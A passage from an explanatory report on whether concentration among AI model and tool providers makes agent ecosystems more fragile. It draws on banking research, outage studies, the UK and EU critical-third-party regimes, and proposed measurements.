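On the other hand, governments tend to rescue large banks because their collapse would hurt so many people. When a bank expects a rescue, it and its lenders have less reason to be careful. Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine's *Bank Concentration and Fragility* also describes the worry that banks can become too big to discipline and use their influence to shape the rules. If a large bank does fail, more people and businesses lose their bank than if a small one fails.

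*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) added an argument about borrowers. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between a safe project that always returns $110 and a risky one that returns $114 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the risky project fails, the business goes bankrupt and the bank bears the loss.

| Interest on the loan | What the business keeps from the safe project | What it keeps on average from the risky project |
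|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | $6 | $5 |
| 8 percent | $2 | $3 |

The business picks the safe project at 4 percent interest and the risky one at 8 percent. Banks that charge more because they have few competitors may therefore end up with riskier loans. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010) pointed out in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* that higher interest also brings in more money from the borrowers who repay. When they included both effects, the risk of bank failure was generally highest in markets with very little or very intense competition.

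The argument about profits applies fairly well to AI providers, because a profitable provider can pay for spare capacity and has a reputation to protect. The argument about borrowers applies only loosely. For example, a shop might respond to higher prices from its model provider by dismissing the staff who check its agent's refunds.

### What the crises show

Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine (2006), in *Bank concentration, competition, and crises*, studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997, which had 47 systemic crises in that period. They measured concentration as the three largest banks' share of all bank assets. After adjusting for growth, inflation and other economic conditions, they found that more concentrated systems were less likely to have a crisis. A country one standard deviation above the average in concentration had about a 1 percentage point lower chance of a crisis each year. That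 is a large effect, because the average chance was roughly 4 percent a year (47 crises in at most 69 × 18 = 1,242 country-years).

The study can't show that concentration prevented the crises. It averaged each country's concentration over 1988 to 1997, after some of the crises had happened, and a crisis can change a market by forcing mergers or bringing in new banks. The period also ends a decade before the 2008 crisis. The evidence from individual countries is mixed. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, while Canada, which had about ten banks, lost none. Iceland's banking system was also highly concentrated, but its three largest banks collapsed within days of each other in October 2008.

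In the same study, Beck and colleagues found that rules restricting competition, such as barriers to opening a new bank, were associated with more crises. This is compatible with their main result because concentration is not the same as a lack of competition. If a country has 500 towns with a different bank in each, its national HHI is very low, but nobody has a choice of bank. If two national banks had branches in every town instead, the HHI would be at least 5,000, but they would compete for every customer. Similarly, two AI providers whose customers can easily leave may compete harder than ten whose customers can't.

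Schaeck, Čihák and Wolfe (2009) separated concentration from competition in *Are Competitive Banking Systems More Stable?*, a study of 45 countries. They measured competition by how closely banks' revenues follow their costs. When costs rise, banks in a fully competitive market have to pass on the whole increase, whereas a monopolist's revenue falls. More competitive systems had fewer crises, which fits the earlier finding about restrictive rules. But after adjusting for competition, more concentrated systems had more crises, the reverse of what Beck and colleagues found. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) also found a higher risk of failure in more concentrated markets, using data on individual banks in the United States and 134 other countries.

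*Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies. The estimates varied systematically with how researchers defined competition and stability. Taken together, they showed little relationship between competition and stability in either direction, even after corrections for the tendency to publish striking results.

After decades of studying bank data, researchers still disagree about whether concentration makes banking systems more fragile or more resilient. The HHI alone is therefore unlikely to predict how often agent ecosystems break down.

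### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

Banks also lend to each other, so the pattern of these loans may matter as much as the banks' sizes. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proved that dense links between banks make a system more stable when losses are small but more fragile when losses are large.

Suppose ten banks each have a buffer of $10 million. When one suffers a loss, its buffer absorbs the first $10 million and the rest is split equally among the banks that lent to it. A bank fails if its share of the loss exceeds its buffer. In one system, all ten banks lend to each other. In the other, they lend only within two separate groups of five.

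| Loss at one bank | Failures with all ten linked | Failures with two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 1 | 1 |
| $60 million | 1 | 5 |
| $150 million | 10 | 5 |

The ten linked banks can absorb a loss of up to $100 million, the total of their buffers, while a group of five can absorb up to $50 million. If the loss exceeds $100 million, the links only spread the damage, and splitting the banks into two unlinked groups of five saves half of them.

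AI providers are linked in a similar way when customers switch between them, and their spare capacity is the buffer. In the earlier example, ten equal providers with 25 percent spare capacity could absorb up to two failures even if all the affected customers switched, though two would use up all the spare capacity of the other eight. If three fail, the remaining seven must take on 30 percent of all traffic but have room for only 17.5 percent. If they accept it all and collapse, every agent stops.

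Now suppose the ten providers are split into two groups of five, and customers can switch only within their own group. Any three failures would bring down one group and leave the other running. But two failures in the same group would also bring that group down, whereas the providers would have coped with two failures if customers could switch among all ten. Whether to allow switching among all ten therefore depends on how often several providers fail together.

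### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank owes its depositors money on demand but has lent most of it out for years. If enough depositors panic and withdraw their money, even a bank with sound loans can fail. Customers can't start this kind of run on an AI provider. If half of them leave, the others get faster answers, at least until the lost revenue becomes a problem. The danger is that those who leave all move to the same provider and overload it.

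A central bank can lend a sound bank as much cash as it needs within hours because it creates the money, but nobody can make chips that fast. Government money could save an AI company from bankruptcy but would not end an outage, and a dominant provider that hopes for such a rescue might be less careful about its finances.

Regulators also make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, and they require more from the largest global banks. AI providers face no equivalent duty to keep spare capacity. Copying the rule would be awkward because a bank's buffer protects the bank that holds it, whereas when a large AI provider goes down, its customers need spare capacity at its rivals. Extra capacity at the large provider would still help if only one of its data centres failed.

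The shortage of crises is the biggest obstacle to a similar study of AI. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at the same time for at least 34 minutes on 3 September 2026, but economists would not count a half-hour closure of three banks as a banking crisis.

### How financial regulators treat AI suppliers

Banks depend on a few technology companies. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has monitored the risk from this dependence since 2017 and concluded in 2021 that it could grow unless regulators directly oversaw the suppliers, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024). A 2023 law allowed the Treasury to designate a supplier to the financial sector as a Critical Third Party.

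The first four designations, of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. Regulators can demand information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), the companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Oversight covers only the resilience of services to UK finance, and banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

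In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, bringing the total to nine. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury expects the number to stay small. None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee had recommended in January that the government designate critical AI and cloud providers. In July the committee welcomed the first four designations but said that specific AI firms might also need to be designated, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53 percent of financial firms' important, or "high-materiality", systems (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches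 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. The three European financial supervisors used these registers to draw up a first list of critical suppliers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

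Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable. Suppliers can apply for designation voluntarily, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*.

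For now, when a bank uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, financial supervisors oversee Amazon but not Claude's developer. DORA still covers the bank's own use of the model. Shelby explains that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information technology under the act, so the bank must test it and report incidents. US and European regulators were also questioning banks in October about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026).

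These rules work better for outages than for wrong answers. UK regulators require each firm to set an impact tolerance, the most disruption to an important service that it can accept. If a firm sets the tolerance only as a length of time, a model that responds on time but gives wrong answers never exceeds it. Shelby recommends deciding in advance how inaccurate a model's outputs must become before the firm treats the service as failed.

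### Are a few suppliers easier to supervise?

Supervisors can concentrate their effort when there are few providers. Suppose a regulator has 30 inspectors, every provider has one serious weakness, and each inspector at a small provider independently has a 20 percent chance of finding it in a year. With one inspector at each of 30 small providers, the regulator would find 20 percent of the weaknesses on average. With ten inspectors at each of only three providers, it would find 89 percent, provided each was as simple as a small one.

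But a provider with ten times the business may be much harder to inspect. If its complexity cuts each inspector's chance of finding a given weakness to 2 percent, ten inspectors will find it only 18 percent of the time, and the advantage is gone. Large American banks had examiners working full time in their offices before 2008, and several of those banks still needed a government rescue.

The real numbers are close to those in the example. According to PayTechLaw, the European authorities would have about 30 staff for this work from 2026, or between one and two for each of the 19 companies, although national authorities also contribute staff to the inspection teams. UK regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of their oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

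Supervising suppliers also does not address many technology failures. Third parties caused about a third of those in DORA's first annual report, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), so roughly two-thirds would have occurred even with perfect suppliers. Distance also limits supervision. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that European control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries.

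One advantage of having few providers is that a regulator can press them all for the same improvement at once. Clancy's *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (2026) reports that European authorities were urged in December 2026 to act on large technology companies' poor patching. If a few companies patched faster, thousands of banks would benefit.

Regulators may find it hardest to make a dominant supplier follow their recommendations. Under DORA, the overseer can penalize a company that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but its recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, national authorities can order banks to suspend their use of the service. If a bank needed as long as the Pentagon to replace its model, that order would disrupt the bank for months, which could make the threat less credible to the provider.

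## What data could decide the question?

Measuring the five quantities on which the two views differ would help more than comparing the number of AI failures with the HHI. Decades of bank data haven't settled the dispute about banks, so that comparison is unlikely to settle the one about agents.

| Quantity | Result that would favour a few large providers | Result that would favour many small ones |
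|---|---|---|
| Failure rate by provider size | Large providers are down several times less than small ones | Large providers are down about as much as small ones, or more |
| Correlation of failures | Small providers often fail together because they share clouds, networks or libraries | Small providers mostly fail separately |
| Steepness of the harm curve | Stopping half of all agents does about five times the harm of stopping a tenth | It does 25 times the harm or more |
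| Time to detect an integrity failure | Faults come to light much sooner at large providers | Faults come to light no sooner at large providers |
| Speed of repair | Small suppliers' users stay exposed for weeks longer | Small suppliers' users install fixes within days, and central fixes often cause outages |

The harm curve matters most because it determines how much the other rows matter. If harm is proportional to the number of agents that stop, average harm from outages depends only on how much providers are down, not on whether they fail together. If harm grows with the square of that number, correlation matters a great deal. In that case, a correlation of 0.2 between the outages of the ten small providers reduces how much more reliable the three large ones need to be from 3.5 times to 1.3 times.

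Model providers and tool providers need separate measurements. So few companies supply most models that one bad quarter at one of them can reverse a comparison of large and small providers. Tool providers are far more numerous, and Kraishan's census covers enough MCP servers to compare failure rates between heavily and lightly used ones, but someone would first have to count how many agents use each server.

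Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, assembled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI, cloud and developer services from January 2025 to October 2026. Disruptions to developers lasting between one hour and a day totaled 887 hours at OpenAI and 838 at Anthropic. Six other international model companies averaged 96 hours each, and nine Chinese companies averaged 32. These totals and averages don't show that small providers are more reliable, because the six include Google and Meta, and the registry shares the biases of the companies' own status pages.

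The registry gives a first hint about common causes. Among disruptions with a stated cause, 27 percent came from a cloud supplier, 20 percent from new releases or changed settings, and 19 percent from overload. But 95 percent of the companies' status reports left out the root cause. Companies could report causes more often, since Ranganathan and colleagues sorted Microsoft's incidents into four types with very high agreement between raters.

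Data on when outages start is also weak. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) compares operators' reports with users' complaints and finds a lag between the two, so whether two outages appear to start together can depend on which record a researcher uses.

### Why a clean record proves little

No provider's failure has yet caused a catastrophe, but the record is too short to exclude one. Suppose catastrophes strike each provider at an average rate of λ a year, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in *T* provider-years is e^(−λ*T*). The highest rate that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record is

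λ = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

Watching three providers for three years gives nine provider-years of data. If no catastrophe occurs in that time, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is one catastrophe every three years at each provider, or one a year among the three.

Observing ten providers for the same three years without an event lowers the upper bound to one event every ten years per provider, which is still one a year across the market. For an event that disables every provider at once, only calendar years count, so three years without one are still consistent with a rate of one a year.

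Catastrophes could decide the dispute even if they are very rare. Suppose a provider has five ordinary outages a year, and a catastrophe does 1,000 times the harm of one outage. One catastrophe every 200 years would then double the average harm. Ruling out that rate would take 600 provider-years without a catastrophe, which is 200 years with three providers. Old data also lose value quickly because, as Trout and colleagues point out, companies rebuild large parts of the technology every few months.

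The true rate may be far lower than the bound. Insurers have had to judge such risks before. Trout and colleagues write that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy from very little data, partly because of on-site inspections and the insurers' own engineers. Inspectors could count how often each AI safeguard fails by itself, but multiplying those rates would again require assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

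### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Ordinary outages can show how much people lose when a provider becomes unavailable. The timing of an unexpected outage usually has nothing to do with what users are working on, so researchers can treat it as a natural experiment and compare users' work during the outage with their work during similar hours when the provider was available.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Lee estimates in *Accounting for AI in the stock market* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by about 6 percent across eight major outages between February and August 2023.

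A second study, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), covers 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 US stocks during the outages with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading volume among retail investors (private individuals) fell by 5.6 percent. Their trades also became less alike, prices fluctuated about 9 percent less, and trading became slightly cheaper.

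Both studies found calmer prices during outages but explain them differently. Cheng and colleagues think investors had less information to trade on, and that ChatGPT makes prices more accurate in the long run. In He's account, ChatGPT leads many investors to overreact in the same direction, and outages interrupt this. The evidence for overreaction is weaker than the evidence for calmer prices, since most of the main estimates behind it are not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If He's account is right, though, the dominant provider did more to destabilise the market while it was working than while it was down.

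Wu's registry allows a test with automated traders. Ethereum, a public blockchain, records both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell to 67 percent of its usual level. It was still at 66 percent two days later, then rose to 123 percent on the third day, which made up about a quarter of the earlier loss. That rebound could be due to chance.

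During outages, programs already in use kept looking for price differences at 99 percent of their usual rate. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral were much rarer, but these come in bursts, and Wu draws no conclusion about the cause. The traders had evidently used AI to write programs that then ran without it. An agent that calls a model at every step would have stopped. A firm could therefore reduce its dependence on AI providers by having a model write ordinary software for routine work.

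None of these studies had data on who switched to another model, so they measure the harm left after switching better than the harm that would occur if the substitutes failed too. Cheng told Lee that fears of a market shutdown were "unwarranted because competing tools are available". Researchers could test whether those tools limit the harm by comparing outages of ChatGPT alone with the rare times when its rivals are also down. If losing two providers at once does more harm than the two separate losses combined, the harm curve is steep.

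### Two bans and a broken tool

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, and access returned on 28 April. Three analyses used public activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, to compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring or similar countries.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 users. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell by about half for two business days, then recovered. Releases are rare, at about 2.4 per 100 user-days, and broader measures of output showed no clear change.

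*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), by the same researchers, reached a different result with more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban. Experienced ones did slightly less routine work, with no overall change. One possible reason is that beginners had been spending time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

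The third analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), followed 88,022 users for 16 weeks and found that productivity was 6.4 percent lower without ChatGPT. The estimated effect evidently depends on which users researchers include, what they measure and how long they follow them. Italy's ban also left most substitutes for ChatGPT available, including GitHub's Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and Italians could get around it with a virtual private network.

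A ban in 2026 gives a cleaner test with coding agents. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its new Claude Fable 5 model. To comply, Anthropic disabled the model for everyone but kept its older models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The suspension lasted 19 days.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 Fable users with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Before Fable's suspension, 82 percent of the Fable users' proposed code changes named Fable, and during the suspension 75 percent named Opus 4.8. The share of changes merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable users proposed slightly more changes per day during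 the suspension than before Fable's release.

Losing one model did little measurable harm here, but these developers could switch to a similar model from the same company without changing tools. The measure also had little room to change, because more than 90 percent of their proposals were already succeeding. In a sample Hua checked, developers had merged 95 percent of the proposals themselves, so worse code could have been merged just as easily.

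Comparable evidence about tools is scarce. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) describes four trading agents that shared an execution engine, the software that places their orders. From 13 to 25 August, a changed setting stopped the engine from closing trades at preset losses or gains, and other processes closed 30 positions instead. Those trades made money for one agent, perhaps because the market was rising sharply. Without them, its summed returns drop from +9.9 to −4.7 percentage points. The same fault might have been ruinous in a falling market, so one such event is weak evidence of the average harm.

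### Studies that researchers could run

A gateway's logs record which model an agent tried first, whether the request failed and which model eventually answered. With logs from several gateways, researchers could measure how many agents switch in an outage, how long switching takes and whether the backup becomes overloaded. The main confounder is that firms using gateways are probably better prepared for outages than others. The logs don't record whether the backup finished the task correctly. Similar logs for connectors would show how many tools have any substitute. A shop, for example, usually has only one order database.

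Shutdown drills would avoid much of this selection. A firm could cut off a random tenth of its agents from their model provider for an hour and compare them with the rest, then repeat the drill with a connector. If many firms took part, organisers could stop a tenth of all participating agents one week and half of them another week. If total harm grows with the square of the share stopped, the harm per stopped agent would be five times as large in the larger drill. But staff would be ready, and rival providers would not face the surge of a real outage, so drills would probably underestimate the harm. Trout and colleagues already recommend that insurers use chaos testing (deliberately breaking parts of a system) where it suits the client's system.

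Drills could also measure how long customers take to notice wrong answers. A provider could send slightly wrong answers to customers who had agreed to a test, without telling them when. Customers who expect a fault look harder for one, so they would notice sooner than they would in a real failure. Comparing large and small providers could still be informative if their customers were equally alert.

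Simulations could test disasters that nobody would cause on purpose in a real market. Researchers could give thousands of agents the same tasks, vary only the providers' shares, and then introduce the same outages, bad updates and attacks. A market with ten providers would normally include weaker models than a market with three, so differences in the results could reflect model quality rather than diversity. Rotating the models through the different shares over many runs would help separate the two. The results would also depend on the rules researchers write for switching and repair, which is a harder problem to solve. Few people do this kind of work, and Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study failures among interacting agents full-time.

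To compare how quickly hosted and self-run software is repaired, researchers could wait for a flaw in a connector that some customers use on the developer's servers and others run themselves. They could check both the hosted and self-run copies every day with a harmless request and record when each stopped being vulnerable. Studying a single flaw would hold severity constant, but not how carefully owners maintain their copies. As with the scans of Ollama servers, outside checks would also miss every copy that isn't open to the internet. A similar test for models could compare a hosted open model with downloaded copies after someone publishes an attack that works on both.

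### Mapping who depends on whom

These studies would show what happens to the agents in a sample. Applying the results to the whole ecosystem requires a map of its dependencies, and much of that map doesn't exist. Besides the shares of agents that use the same model providers, tools and data sources, Trout and colleagues list several other things that nobody systematically tracks:

- the share that relies on the same two or three clouds or other key services
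- which agents deal with each other, and how much traffic passes between them
- where a single failure would cut off many of them.

They also suggest recording the age and size of the models in use and the share of agents certified to strong safety standards.

Separate totals for each layer would not be enough. If 55 percent of agents use one model provider and 40 percent run on one cloud, a failure of both could stop from 55 to 95 percent of agents, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

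Model dependencies are easier to map than tool dependencies. A firm's bills show which models it uses, although they may not show which provider is behind an agent it buys from someone else. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers work with model providers to track their clients' usage. Agents may choose tools while they work, so a list of contracts would miss many of those tools. Researchers would need logs of the tool calls.

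UK financial firms already have to map what each important service depends on. But Shelby argues that firms often leave AI off these maps, because one team checks models for accuracy and fairness while another is responsible for keeping services running. Shelby recommends sorting AI dependencies by how critical the service is and how easily the firm could replace the supplier. If regulators collected these ratings, they could estimate how many agents could switch suppliers.

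### What incident-reporting laws would add

The incident reports that DORA requires can show how often suppliers cause trouble, for models as well as tools, but only in EU finance.

The EU's AI Act covers more industries but fewer kinds of failure. It requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and the most capable general-purpose models. These include deaths, major damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An outage that stopped refund agents at 10,000 shops would probably not qualify. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. An agreement reached in May 2026 postpones the main high-risk rules to December 2027 or later, though Shelby described it in July as still awaiting formal adoption. Trout and colleagues add that much of the reported information will go only to regulators.

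Two other laws, the EU's NIS2 directive and the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, deal with cybersecurity incidents at important services. They are more likely to cover a failure at a large cloud provider than one at the developer of a small connector, even if thousands of agents use that connector.

Definitions can distort a public database too. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) said the July outage caused no harm under the database's framework. Six weeks later, OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) described the September outages as a direct harm to users' ability to use the services. The number of harmful incidents counted in this database could therefore depend on which reasoning was applied.

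Even complete incident reports would not give failure rates, because a rate also requires the number of agents or hours at risk. Reports tend to omit near misses, such as a bad update that engineers stopped just in time. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation, and cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients bury damaging information. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. For other incidents and near misses, they suggest a voluntary, anonymous database at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. Such a database should hide who sent a report but keep the supplier's name and the exact time, because analysts need both to tell whether two firms' failures had the same cause.
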